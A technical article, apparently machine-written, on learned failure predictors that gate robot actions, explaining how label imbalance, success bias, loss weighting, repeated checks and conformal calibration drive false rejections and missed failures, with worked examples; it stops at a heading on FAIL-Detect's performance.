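# Learned failure predictors in robotics: label imbalance, success bias and the cost of false rejection

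## What a failure predictor does and the two errors it can make

A learned failure predictor is a model that estimates how likely a robot's current action, or its whole attempt at a task, is to fail. Engineers train it on records of earlier attempts. It runs beside the robot's policy, the learned controller that turns camera images and joint readings into movements, and outputs a score. The score doesn't affect the robot until engineers add a threshold and let the result stop the robot, which makes the predictor a gate. A gate can cause harm by stopping a trial (one attempt, from start to success, failure or timeout) that would have succeeded.

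Gating is one use of a "verifier", which *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) defines as anything that takes a context and a candidate behaviour and returns a score. The paper surveys roughly 150 verifiers. Engineers use their scores to select training data, rank policies, provide a reward in training, and gate actions at run time. For gating, the survey's table of uses lists hardware damage as the consequence of an error, which covers letting a bad action through but not blocking a good one. Elsewhere, the survey does address false alarms, noting that a monitor that calls for human help must be selective enough to limit the human effort.

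### From observation to stop

A hypothetical picking arm runs 1,000 trials without a gate. Of these, 950 succeed and 50 fail: 30 missed grasps, 15 drops and 5 collisions. Its failure prevalence, the share of trials that fail when nothing intervenes, is 5%. In a typical trial, the cameras capture an image of a cup, and the policy proposes an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that ends with the gripper closing. A gate meant to prevent a bad grasp must intervene before the gripper closes.

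In *ContactGuard*, Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi (2026) built a gate of this kind for a real two-armed robot with three cameras. Their software scans the upcoming chunk for the point where the gripper command switches from open to closed. When that point is close enough, one network compresses the recent camera images into a vector, and a second network predicts how the vector will change if the arm carries out the planned movements, up to shortly after the planned closure. A logistic classifier then converts the predicted vector into a probability of failure. If the probability exceeds a threshold τ, the arm aborts before contact. Otherwise the policy continues unchanged. The team fitted the classifier with roughly 250 labelled grasp attempts per task and chose τ once per task on separate validation trials.

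A robot can respond to a predicted failure by aborting, replanning, switching to a fallback behaviour or asking a person. In *RoboBRIDGE* (2026), a lightweight check runs during execution. If it reports a failure with high confidence, the robot halts while a second model diagnoses the cause and picks the least demanding correction that would fix it. A false alarm does much less harm if it leads to a two-second retry than if it leads to a walk across the warehouse.

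The rule that turns scores into alarms also affects which errors a predictor makes. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) presents FIPER, a monitor with one score for unfamiliar observations and another for uncertainty in the policy's actions. With the same scores, requiring both to cross their thresholds gave far fewer false alarms than requiring only one, and still caught 91% of failures. The paper nonetheless recommends requiring only one where a failure could endanger people or break something expensive.

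### Before, during and after an action

ContactGuard scores an action before the robot executes it. One argument for scoring it early is that a scene can look normal even when the planned movement is about to cause a failure, as Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReAP*. Their monitor computes one risk score from the current image and another from a prediction of how the scene will look after the proposed chunk of actions. It raises an alarm if either score crosses its own threshold.

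The current-image score is an example of monitoring during a trial. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, formally defines this task as classifying, at each time step and as early as possible, whether the policy will fail if it continues, using only the states and actions so far. Agia separates erratic motion, which needs a fast alarm because the arm may hit something, from stalling or drifting, where the alarm can come later.

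A success detector judges whether a command or a whole trial succeeded after it has ended. This is too late to rescue the attempt, but the judgment determines whether the robot moves on and which label goes into the training set. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) tests the effect of errors by corrupting a success detector's output at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. Errors at 10% did no harm. At higher rates, false reports of completion hurt performance badly, probably because the planner moved on to the next command with the last one unfinished. False reports of non-completion did moderate harm, since a later check usually corrected them. According to the paper, a real detector's errors may persist from one check to the next, which the random corruption did not imitate.

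A gate that stops the trial at its first alarm gets no such correction. Suppose a monitor checks the arm 100 times in a trial, and each check has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm. The gate would then stop about 9.5% of good trials. Real errors are rarely independent, so the exact figure will differ, but a per-check error rate is little use for judging a gate until it is converted into a per-trial rate.

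### The two errors and their rates

| | Trial would have succeeded | Trial would have failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gate stops it | False rejection | Failure caught |
| Gate lets it run | Success kept | Missed failure |

The false-rejection rate is the number of false rejections divided by the number of trials that would have succeeded. Zheng and colleagues call this the false-abort rate. The missed-failure rate is the number of missed failures divided by the number of trials that would have failed. Agia counts by trial, so a single warning at any time step makes a successful trial a false alarm and a failed trial a detection.

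When the gate stops a trial, testers cannot see whether the trial would have succeeded, so they cannot check the gate's decision. They can avoid this problem by running the gate in shadow mode, where it records its decisions but does not stop the robot.

Papers also differ in which outcome they call "positive", so readers need to check this before comparing them. Most work on failure detection treats failure as positive, so a false positive is a false alarm. Work on success detection treats success as positive. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, for example, a false positive is a command wrongly reported as complete. Under that convention, a blocked safe action is a false negative. Wan and colleagues use both conventions in one survey. Their account of runtime monitors uses "false-positive rate" for alarms on successful trials, but their list of recommended metrics describes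 a false positive as training on a failure and a false negative as throwing away usable data. The terms "false rejection" and "missed failure" mean the same thing under either convention.

### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of trials that the gate handles correctly. On the picking arm, where 950 of 1,000 trials succeed, a gate that accepts every trial is 95% accurate but catches no failures, while a gate that rejects every trial is 5% accurate. Training a predictor to maximize accuracy can therefore bias it toward accepting everything.

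Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures stopped and the share of successes left alone, so the larger class no longer has an advantage. Both useless gates now score 50%. The table adds two hypothetical gates that partly separate failures from successes.

| Gate | Failures stopped (of 50) | Successes stopped (of 950) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 95% | 50% |
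| Rejects everything | 50 | 950 | 5% | 50% |
| Gate A | 40 | 95 | 89.5% | 85% |
| Gate B | 50 | 285 | 71.5% | 85% |

Accuracy is a poor measure of a gate, because Gates A and B are both less accurate than the gate that never intervenes. Their equal balanced accuracy is also misleading, because Gate B catches ten more failures than Gate A but rejects 190 more attempts that would have succeeded. That may be worthwhile if the ten failures include all the collisions, but probably isn't if they are all missed grasps.

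Published results contain the same ambiguity. Liu and colleagues compared monitors on a simulated manipulation benchmark, and two of the existing methods they tested had almost the same balanced accuracy. Diff-DAgger scored 0.531 when monitoring a policy called π0, and SAFE-LSTM scored 0.528 when monitoring a policy called OpenVLA. The paper also reports the mean alarm time and a time-weighted balanced accuracy, and the three figures together determine both error rates. Averaged over five threshold settings, Diff-DAgger raised alarms on about 93% of successful trials and missed about 1% of failures, while SAFE-LSTM raised alarms on about 11% of successful trials and missed about 84% of failures. Diff-DAgger also had the earliest average alarm of all the monitors tested on π0, as expected of a monitor that almost always raises one.

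AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates the scores without depending on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed trial has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. The picking arm's trials form 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.96 means that the scores order 45,600 of them correctly. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5.

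AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a predictor with a perfect AUROC can still be useless as a gate if its threshold is badly set. Suppose that in 1,000 trials, every successful trial scores between 0.6 and 0.7 and every failed trial between 0.8 and 0.9. The AUROC is 1.0, but a threshold of 0.5 stops every trial and a threshold of 0.95 stops none. The gate works only if the threshold is between 0.7 and 0.8.

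The live tests by Zheng and colleagues show a milder version of this. On 50 box grasps, their gate and a simpler direct-prediction baseline had nearly the same AUROC (0.966 and 0.963), but the gate rejected 7 of the 28 good grasps (25%) and the baseline rejected 11 (39%). On cups, the gate had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.960 but a false-rejection rate of only 8%.

Failures were also far more common in those tests than on the invented picking arm. Of the 50 box grasps, 22 failed, and the gate stopped all of them, so 22 of its 29 stops were correct. If the gate kept the same error rates on the picking arm, including its 25% false-rejection rate, it would stop all 50 failures and about 238 of the 950 successes, and only about one stop in six would be correct.

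Papers now commonly report AUROC with a false-alarm rate, which is better than reporting either alone, but small samples limit what the two measures can show. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.84 for its main monitor on a physical robot, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 1.00, and a false-alarm rate of 13%. Each of the two robot tasks had only eight successful attempts, so a single false alarm changes a task's false-alarm rate by 12.5 percentage points.

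### Where success bias comes from

A training set has a label imbalance when one outcome is much more common than the other, and in robotics the common outcome is usually success. Some of the imbalance reflects how often the robot succeeds. The rest is success bias, an excess of successes that comes from how people collect, filter or label the trials.

Most robot datasets are collected to teach policies by imitation, and a fumbled attempt is a bad example to imitate. In *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, a survey of robot training data, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) conclude that most datasets remain strongly biased toward successful expert demonstrations, with failed and near-failed attempts often discarded or only coarsely labelled. Automatic data generation can produce the same bias. MimicGen, one of the systems that Wan and colleagues describe, adapts a few human demonstrations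 into thousands of simulated trials and keeps only those that pass the task's success check.

Some robot datasets do include failures. *RoboMIND* (2024) has about 5,000 failed trajectories that its team identified and categorised during quality inspection. But many of these are failures by human operators, whose mistakes may not resemble those of a learned policy. Ye and colleagues also argue that a plain success-or-failure label is not enough, because it doesn't record when or why a trial went wrong. Such labels would not distinguish the picking arm's five collisions from its 45 less serious failures.

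Failures are even scarcer when the policy is good. At a 5% failure rate the arm needs 1,000 trials to produce 50 failures, and at 1% it would need 5,000. Researchers often test monitors on policies that fail much more often than this. The four simulated settings in the comparison by Liu and colleagues had success rates between 48% and 80%. On the physical robot in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, failures outnumbered successes, but the monitors had at most 11 failures to learn from in one task and 14 in the other.

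Some trials are wrongly labelled as successes because many automatic checks in simulation test only the final state of the scene. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) describes trials in which something went wrong partway through but the simulator still recorded a success. An alarm during such a trial counts as a false rejection, so wrong labels distort both a gate's training and its measured error.

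*How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) examined false successes in two simulated two-armed tasks. A check based on the arms' joint data flagged 500 trials of each task as successful, but the simulator's record of object positions showed that 238 of the cube-transfer trials (47.6%) and 159 of the peg-insertion trials (31.8%) had failed. Bedi provoked these failures by shifting the objects and varying their friction, so the percentages do not estimate how often real datasets are wrong. The attempt to recover the true labels may be more widely useful. A classifier using only joint data found 97% of the false successes in cube transfer but 65% in peg insertion, where one using the final camera image found 94%. Bedi considers the joint-data figures optimistic because they depend on velocity differences so small that noise in a real robot's sensors would hide them.

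## How training on mostly successful trials leads to accepting or rejecting everything

Training on mostly successful trials usually produces a gate that accepts too much, or in the extreme case everything. A network that minimises its number of mistakes predicts failure only when an image makes failure more likely than success, which few images do when failures are rare.

A gate can also end up rejecting everything, even though its training data contains few failures. This can happen when engineers correct for the imbalance, for example by giving failures more weight in training or setting a strict limit on missed failures. It can also result from how they collected the successes.

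### Why minimising mistakes leads to accepting everything

*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) gives a one-step example that can be solved exactly. A robot observes a number o between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. A disturbance ε, which the robot cannot observe, comes from the same range. The attempt fails if o + ε is at least c, a threshold that determines how common failures are. With c = 1, 12.5% of attempts fail.

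The best prediction depends on the chance of failure at each observation. With c = 1, an attempt fails only if ε is at least 1 − o, which has probability o/2 when o is positive and zero when o is negative. The chance of failure is 10% at o = 0.2 and 45% at o = 0.9, and it reaches 50% only at o = 1. Success is more likely everywhere else, so the most accurate predictor never predicts failure. It misses every failure but is right 87.5% of the time. More data would not help, since the calculation already uses the exact probabilities.

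The observation is still useful for predicting failure. A further calculation from the same assumptions gives o an AUROC of about 0.88 as a failure score. A gate that stopped every attempt with o above 0.25 would catch about 94% of failures, but it would also stop about 29% of the attempts that would have succeeded. It would be wrong on about 27% of all attempts, more than double the error rate of a gate that never stops an attempt, so training that counts all mistakes equally will not produce such a gate.

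Farid and colleagues vary c to show how the best predictor changes with the share of failures. The table gives the results of their formulas at five values of c.

| c | Attempts that fail | Failures missed | Successes stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 87.5% | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 28.1% | 44.4% | 13.0% |
| 0.75 | 19.5% | 64.0% | 6.8% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 100% | 0% |

Only the failure threshold changes between rows; the observation and the disturbance keep the same ranges. When 87.5% of attempts fail, the best predictor rejects everything. Plain training can therefore also produce a gate that rejects everything if the training trials come from a robot that mostly fails.

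Real camera images can be much more informative than o. On the hypothetical picking arm, where 5% of trials fail, the odds of success before looking at any image are 19 to 1. Failure becomes the better guess only if an image is more than 19 times as likely to appear in a failed trial as in a successful one. An image of the gripper closing beside the cup may well exceed that ratio, but an image of a slightly tilted cup probably won't. If the arm improved until it failed on only 1% of trials, the required ratio would rise to 99.

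Farid and colleagues also ran an experiment with a similar share of failures, in which a robot arm picked up mugs using a policy that failed about 12% of the time in simulation. They trained failure predictors for this policy by minimising a bound on the overall error rate. In 30 trials on a real arm, the predictors flagged all four failures and wrongly flagged two of the 26 successes. Four failures are too few to estimate a miss rate, but the result shows that an imbalance of this size need not produce a predictor that accepts everything.

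When a network accepts or rejects everything, the problem may be in its scores or only in the threshold. Many networks train with cross-entropy, a loss that is lowest on average when each output equals the true probability of failure. When failures are rare, such a network may still give riskier images higher scores, but with hardly any above 0.5. Lowering the threshold then gives a working gate. If the network gives nearly the same score to every image, no threshold will help.

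### Giving failures more weight

A common way to stop a predictor from ignoring failures is to weight each outcome in inverse proportion to its frequency. The picking arm has 19 successes for every failure, so each failure counts 19 times as much as a success in the training loss, and the two outcomes have equal total weight. Repeating each failure 19 times in the training set has much the same effect.

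The weights change what the output means. If an image's true probability of failure is p and the weight on failures is w, the ideal output of a network trained with cross-entropy is

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

Some images, such as the first image of a trial, with the arm at rest and the cup on the table, carry no information about the outcome. The probability of failure for such an image is the overall rate of 5%, so its score is 19(0.05) / (19(0.05) + 0.95) = 0.5. If engineers keep the usual threshold of 0.5, every such image scores exactly at the threshold.

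Small errors in the network's output then determine whether the robot stops. If these errors are as likely to raise a score as to lower it, about half of the uninformative images will exceed the threshold. If the errors are also independent, a trial that starts with five uninformative images has a 97% chance of at least one alarm. The gate would reject nearly every trial before the arm had done anything that could fail.

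One precaution is to leave such images out. In the mug experiment, the gripper does not reach the mug in the first two of the five steps, so Farid and colleagues trained their predictors only on the last three.

Engineers can also keep the weights and convert the score back into a probability:

p = q / (q + w(1 − q))

With w = 19, a score of 0.5 converts to a 5% chance of failure, a score of 0.9 to about 32%, and a score of 0.95 to 50%. About two in three trials with a weighted score of 0.9 would therefore succeed, although the score may look like near-certain failure. If inverse-frequency weights gave the two outcomes equal weight in training, w in this second formula should be the current ratio of successes to failures. At a failure rate of 1%, w becomes 99 and a score of 0.9 converts to an 8% chance of failure. The conversion assumes that failures and successes still look the way they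 did in training and that the network's outputs are close to ideal, so engineers need to check it on held-out trials.

Choosing the weights also means choosing how heavily to count a missed failure relative to a false rejection. A weighted score exceeds 0.5 when wp is greater than 1 − p. If one missed failure is as bad as w false rejections, wp is the expected loss from letting the trial run and 1 − p is the expected loss from stopping it. On the picking arm, using inverse-frequency weights with a threshold of 0.5 therefore means counting one missed failure as heavily as 19 false rejections.

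That ratio may be too low for a collision and is probably far too high for a missed grasp that the arm can retry. It depends on how often the arm fails, not on how serious a failure is. If a better policy reduced the failure rate to 1%, recomputed inverse-frequency weights would imply a ratio of 99 to 1, even though a collision would be just as serious as before.

Weighting does not always make a gate reject everything. In the one-step example with 12.5% failures, the inverse-frequency weight is 7, so the gate stops when o exceeds 0.25. This stops about 29% of successes, as calculated above. Half of the observations are negative, which rules out failure and keeps their scores well below the threshold. A gate is more likely to reject everything when most images carry almost no information about the outcome.

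### Checking many times during a trial

Repeated checks can also push a gate toward rejecting everything. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a good trial has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of passing 100 checks, so the gate stops about 63% of good trials.

The predictor that Farid and colleagues built for a drone receives 20 images a second, so it would make 100 checks in five seconds. A gate with the same 1% error rate would have stopped 95% of good trials after 300 checks, so slow successes are more likely to be rejected than fast ones. Keeping false rejections at 5% over 100 checks would require an error rate of about 0.05% per check.

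Successive images look alike, so in practice errors tend to occur together. Even with a fixed error rate of 1% per check, the share of good trials the gate stops depends on how the errors are grouped. If errors were identical within each block of ten checks, 100 checks would amount to ten independent ones and the gate would stop about 10% of good trials. If all 100 checks in a trial shared the same error, it would stop 1%. In the worst case, each false alarm falls in a different trial and the gate stops every good trial.

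Extra checks make missed failures less likely. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to prove a limit on how often its warning system misses a failure. The system misses a failed trial only if it raises no alarm at any step, and this cannot be more likely than raising no alarm at the final step. A limit on misses at the final step therefore holds for the whole trial. No such argument works for false rejections, which can only increase as the gate makes more checks.

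Engineers can account for repeated checks by setting the threshold from the highest score in each calibration trial, instead of pooling all the images. They can also require two alarms in a row, which reduces the false-rejection rate in the 100-check example from 63% to about 1% if errors are independent. This helps much less when errors persist from one image to the next, and it delays every correct alarm by one check.

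### Setting a stricter limit than the failures can support

A gate may also reject everything because engineers require a very low miss rate but have few failures to prove it with. Conformal prediction uses ranked scores to choose a threshold with an error guarantee. To limit missed failures, engineers can collect scores from N failed trials held out of training. They assume that the next failure is exchangeable with these, meaning that every ordering of the N + 1 trials is equally likely. Ignoring ties, the new failure's score is then equally likely to take any of the N + 1 ranks.

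If the gate stops every trial that scores at least as high as the lowest of the N failures, it will miss the new failure only if that failure scores lower than all N, which has a probability of 1/(N + 1). A lower threshold might catch more failures, but the ranking doesn't guarantee that it will. A gate with a fixed threshold can therefore guarantee a miss rate below 1/(N + 1) only by stopping every trial.

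Feldman and colleagues give this condition for their method. A 5% limit on the miss rate requires 19 failures, and a 1% limit requires 99. At its 5% failure rate, the picking arm would need about 380 trials to collect 19 failures and 1,980 to collect 99. At a 1% failure rate, it would need about 1,900 and 9,900 trials. Additional successes do not reduce the number of failures required. A guarantee for collisions alone would be weaker, because the arm's 1,000 trials include only five collisions, enough to guarantee a miss rate of at most one in six.

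Setting failures aside for calibration makes the shortage worse. Feldman and colleagues had 25 failed flights in one experiment. Their method uses the same failures for classification and calibration, so it could guarantee a miss rate as low as 1/26, or 3.8%. For the standard classifiers in the comparison, they held back 10 failures for calibration, so the lowest miss rate they could guarantee was 1/11, or 9.1%.

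In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) present an algorithm that issues a warning every time if it has data on fewer failures than the target requires. Their proof gives a slightly looser bound, so the algorithm needs more than 19 failures for a 5% target, and they find that about 30 are enough in practice.

They also prove that, with T failures and a target miss rate of ε, no rule that relies only on the order of the scores can guarantee the target with a false-rejection rate below 1 − (1 + T)ε. For 10 failures and a 5% target, this minimum is 45%. To reach it, the gate would have to stop some trials at random, regardless of their scores. A gate with a fixed threshold would have to stop every trial to guarantee the target.

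A weak score leads to rejecting nearly everything, even when failures are plentiful. Luo and colleagues showed this on a dataset of synthetic objects by replacing a grasp network's predictions with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within its limit, but the false-rejection rate was between 90% and 95%. If the scores are unrelated to the outcome, a threshold that catches 95% of failures will also stop about 95% of successes. With the network's real predictions, the false-rejection rate was 11% at a target miss rate of 5%.

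The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. If they set the threshold at the lowest of 19 failure scores, there is about a 38% chance that their particular gate will miss more than 5% of failures. Farid and colleagues make this objection to conformal prediction. Engineers could choose a stricter target, but they would then need to collect more failures to avoid rejecting everything.

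### Treating unfamiliar scenes as failures

Engineers who have recorded very few failures can train a detector on successes alone and have it flag anything unfamiliar. Such a detector typically measures how far an image is from the recorded successes. New lighting or a moved camera can increase that distance for every image.

Suppose engineers set the picking arm's threshold so that 95% of successful trials in the original room have distances below it. If they then move the arm to a brighter room and the distances for all trials rise above the threshold, the gate stops every trial, even though the arm may grasp just as well as before. Farid and colleagues likewise note that an extremely unlikely environment can be benign.

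Feldman and colleagues tested a version of this approach on a simulated quadcopter that had to avoid obstacles unknown to its controller. They flagged any state that was too far from the states in recorded safe flights, using failed flights to set the threshold. This method performed poorly because new starting positions could be far from the recorded flights and trigger false alarms. A version that also used the distance to recorded failures raised fewer false alarms.

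The experiment supports the idea that unfamiliarity causes false rejections, but it does not show a detector rejecting everything. The team plots the false alarms as curves and does not state a rate for this version. The controller also crashed on about half of its flights, so successes and failures were much more balanced than they would be on a reliable robot.

### Collecting successes and failures in different ways

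A predictor may learn to recognise where a trial came from instead of predicting whether it will fail. Suppose engineers train the picking arm's predictor on 950 successful demonstrations by human operators and 50 failed trials by the policy. The operators may move the arm more slowly or pause before closing the gripper. If these habits are consistent enough, the predictor can separate successes from failures perfectly without using any information about the cup. Once the arm is in use, every trial is a policy trial, so the gate rejects everything.

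Ordinary testing would not reveal the mistake. If the held-out trials come from the same two sources, the predictor could have an AUROC of 1.0 on them.

Adding a few successful policy trials only partly solves the problem. In a training set of 900 demonstrations, 50 successful policy trials and 50 failed ones, failures make up 5% of the whole set but half of the policy trials. A predictor that can only tell demonstrations from policy trials would give every policy trial a 50% chance of failure, even if the policy fails only 5% of the time. Engineers could avoid this by keeping all of the policy's successes, or by giving more weight to the ones they keep.

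In the opposite arrangement, engineers would combine failures by human operators, like many of those in RoboMIND, with successes from a policy. A predictor trained on this data could learn to associate human control with failure and accept every policy trial.

These examples follow from how classifiers use any feature that separates their training labels. They do not come from robot experiments, so they do not show how often the problem occurs.

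### How much evidence there is from real systems

The argument so far is mostly mathematical. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Farid and colleagues document a robot gate that came to reject everything because its training trials were mostly successful, and the 90% to 95% false-rejection rate that Luo and colleagues measured came from scores they had deliberately made useless. In the closest robot result, from a comparison by Liu and colleagues, the monitor Diff-DAgger raised alarms on about 93% of successful simulated trials. This is close to rejecting everything, but the error rates alone are not enough to establish the cause.

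The evidence from software is clearer. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write programs that check solutions to 222 software tasks, then ran each program on hidden test cases that included several valid solutions to the same task. Across 19 AI models, the programs accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones.

In the records that the team analysed for nine models, programs that rejected every test case for their task produced between 88% and 96% of false rejections. In a separate set of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, between 68 and 75 of the 222 programs rejected everything. A moderate average false-rejection rate can therefore mean that the gate is useless on about a third of tasks, rather than moderately flawed on all of them.

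The team also examined 16 faulty programs in detail. One program for a banking task left a legitimate tool off its list of permitted tools and rejected all nine valid solutions. Eight of the 16 had never accepted a complete valid solution in the agent's own tests. The team chose these programs to explain known errors, so the examples do not show how common each cause is.

The study shows that a gate that rejects everything can look reliable because it has a high rejection rate for bad cases. It provides no evidence that label imbalance causes a gate to behave this way, because AI agents wrote these programs as explicit code, whereas a robot's failure predictor learns from labelled trials.

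*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a hand-written safety layer for simulated robot arms. One rule replaced the robot's entire action with zeros if the gripper was inside a forbidden zone. The team had mistakenly placed this zone across the middle of the workspace, so the layer discarded 75% to 100% of actions, depending on the task. It prevented at least 98% of safety violations on five of the six tasks, but the robot completed none of the six. The original evaluation recorded violations but not task completion, so the layer appeared to work almost perfectly.

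The lack of completed tasks is weak evidence on its own, because the policies hardly ever succeeded without the safety layer either. Four of the six tasks used randomly initialised policies, and only one task had any success without the layer, at a rate of one episode in 50. The share of discarded actions is stronger evidence, since even a good policy could do little if the layer replaced most of its commands with zeros.

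*A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022) describes a model trained on simulated attempts to stack cubes, with the possible causes of failure set at random. When the model predicts that a placement will probably fail, the robot looks for the closest alternative that should succeed. The share of failures in such training data depends on the ranges that researchers choose for the random values, and it may be much higher than in normal use. If most attempts in the data are failures, plain training favours rejection, as in the first row of the table for the one-step example.

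The model reduced errors by 97% when the robot stacked one cube and by about 75% when it stacked three. These figures measure only prevented failures, so they don't show how many good placements the model would have rejected. A model that changed every placement could also do well on them. A false rejection would do less harm here than on a robot that stops, because this robot goes on to try a corrected placement.

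### Quick checks

The simplest test for a reject-all gate is to run it on trials that succeeded. Yin and colleagues recommend confirming that a verifier accepts a correct solution, and Qin and colleagues suggest checking that a safety layer allows a known-good trajectory. For a learned gate, the trials should come from the policy the robot will use, in the place where it will work, because a gate that has learned to recognise human demonstrations would pass if the successful trials were also demonstrations.

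Ten successful trials are enough to reveal a gate that rejects everything. A gate with a true false-rejection rate of 50% would have only about a 0.1% chance of rejecting all ten. Accepting all ten is much weaker evidence of a good gate, since the true false-rejection rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Engineers should also run the gate on a few known failures, because a gate that accepts everything would also accept all ten successes.

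If the gate fails either test, the following checks can help to find the cause. Most of them need only the recorded scores.

| Possible cause | What to check | Result that points to this cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training that minimises total mistakes | The scores of failed and successful trials, before applying the threshold | Failures tend to score higher, but almost none reach the threshold |
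| Extra weight on failures | The average score of the first image in each trial | The average is close to 0.5, and so is the threshold |
| Many checks per trial | The false-rejection rate for short and long successful trials | The rate rises with the number of checks |
| Too few failures | The number of failed trials in the calibration set, N | The target miss rate is below 1/(N + 1) |
| A score unrelated to the outcome | The false-rejection rate after shuffling the scores between trials and setting the threshold again | The rate hardly changes |
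| Unfamiliar scenes | Successful trials with new lighting, camera positions or starting positions | The gate accepts the familiar successes and stops most of the new ones |
| Different sources for successes and failures | The scores of successful policy trials and successful demonstrations | The policy's successes score like failures |

Engineers should find out why a gate rejects everything before they raise its threshold. If most images score close to 0.5, moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.55 could make the gate accept everything instead.

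## The case for learning from successful trials alone

Training a monitor on successes alone avoids the shortage of failure data, which is a good argument for the approach. A monitor trained this way may reject successful trials in unfamiliar scenes, but supporters have several replies to that objection.

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can list in advance all the ways a robot will fail. They ran a single policy on a simple simulated task, putting a square nut on a peg, and found six kinds of failure. The nut slipped out of the gripper early or late, ended up tilted on the peg in three different ways, or never left the table. A classifier trained on five of these might not recognise the sixth.

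Failures can also be expensive or dangerous to collect, though this varies. Xu and colleagues cite a project that needed about 2,000 trajectories to train a failure classifier, but its robot reset the task by itself and collected them in roughly two hours. Collecting that many would be much harder if failures broke things or a person had to reset the task each time.

Successful trials are usually available already, because they were collected as demonstrations to train the policy. There is no particular reason to expect a policy trained only on successes to act well in a scene unlike any of them, so an unfamiliar scene is at least some evidence that the policy will fail.

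Successes are also the data engineers need to limit false rejections. The 1/(N + 1) limit now applies to successful trials, so 19 of them are enough to limit the false-rejection rate to 5%. The picking arm produces 19 successes in about 20 trials, but needs about 380 trials to produce 19 failures.

### Reducing each moment to one score

Xu and colleagues' method, FAIL-Detect, first reduces the robot's observations and planned actions to a single number at each time step. In their towel-folding task, an observation consists of 4,176 numbers computed from camera images and joint readings, and the planned action chunk adds 320 more.

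They compared nine ways of computing the score. The most consistent, logpZO, uses only the observation. The team trains a network f on successful demonstrations to turn observations into random noise from a standard normal distribution. For a new observation O, the noise estimate and the score are

Z = O + f(O)

score = Z₁² + Z₂² + … + Z_d²

If O resembles the training data, Z should look like ordinary noise, and the score should be close to d, the number of dimensions. An unfamiliar observation tends to score higher.

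The network learns from human demonstrations, but engineers set the threshold with the policy's own successful trials. If the policy moves differently from the demonstrators, its scores may be higher throughout, and the threshold rises with them. This helps avoid treating every policy trial as a failure.

### Turning the scores into a band

Scores normally rise and fall during a trial, so a fixed threshold suits them badly. FAIL-Detect uses a functional conformal band, which is an upper limit that changes over time. Engineers build it in four steps:

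1. They set aside some calibration successes and average their scores at each time t to get the mean, μ(t).
2. They use the other n successes, the "width trials", to find how far a successful score can rise above the mean. For each width trial, they compute D, the largest value of (score(t) − μ(t)) / s(t) at any time.
3. They sort the n values of D and take the k-th smallest as h, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the share of successes they are willing to stop.
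4. They set the upper limit at μ(t) + h·s(t). The gate stops a new trial as soon as its score exceeds this limit.

The function s(t) controls the shape of the band. If it is constant, the band has the same width throughout, and if it is larger where successes vary more, the band is wider there. (The formula that Xu and colleagues print for D subtracts the score from the mean. This appears to be a slip, since it would measure how far the score falls.)

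Suppose engineers check the picking arm at three moments and are willing to stop 10% of successes. The mean scores are 2.0 during the approach, 5.0 during the grasp and 3.0 during the lift. With s(t) = 1, the nine width trials have D values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5. Since k = 10 × 0.9 = 9, h is the ninth smallest value, 1.5.

| | Approach | Grasp | Lift | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
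| Mean score | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | |
| Upper limit | 3.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | |
| Cup slips during the lift | 2.4 | 5.8 | 5.1 | Gate stops the arm during the lift |
| Cup falls later, out of view | 2.1 | 5.2 | 3.3 | Missed failure |
| Average success in a brighter room | 4.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | False rejection during the approach |

A constant threshold could easily have missed the slipping cup. If the 1.5 rise in one of the width trials came during the grasp, that trial's score reached 6.5, and a constant threshold would have to be at least 6.5 to accept all nine width trials.

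### What the guarantee covers

If a new success is exchangeable with the nine width trials, its D has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding all of theirs. In general, the band stops at most a share α of successful trials, averaged over the calibration sets engineers might have collected. Because D is the largest rise at any time in a trial, the limit applies to the whole trial, and checking more often cannot push the false-rejection rate above α. SAFE, a predictor that also trains on failures, uses the same kind of band.

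The guarantee requires successful trials in deployment to resemble those used for calibration. It no longer applies in the brighter room, where every score in the example is 2.0 higher.

The guarantee also does not limit missed failures, since a gate that never stops the robot satisfies it for any α. Engineers who train only on successful trials therefore still need failed trials for testing.

### How FAIL-Detect performed

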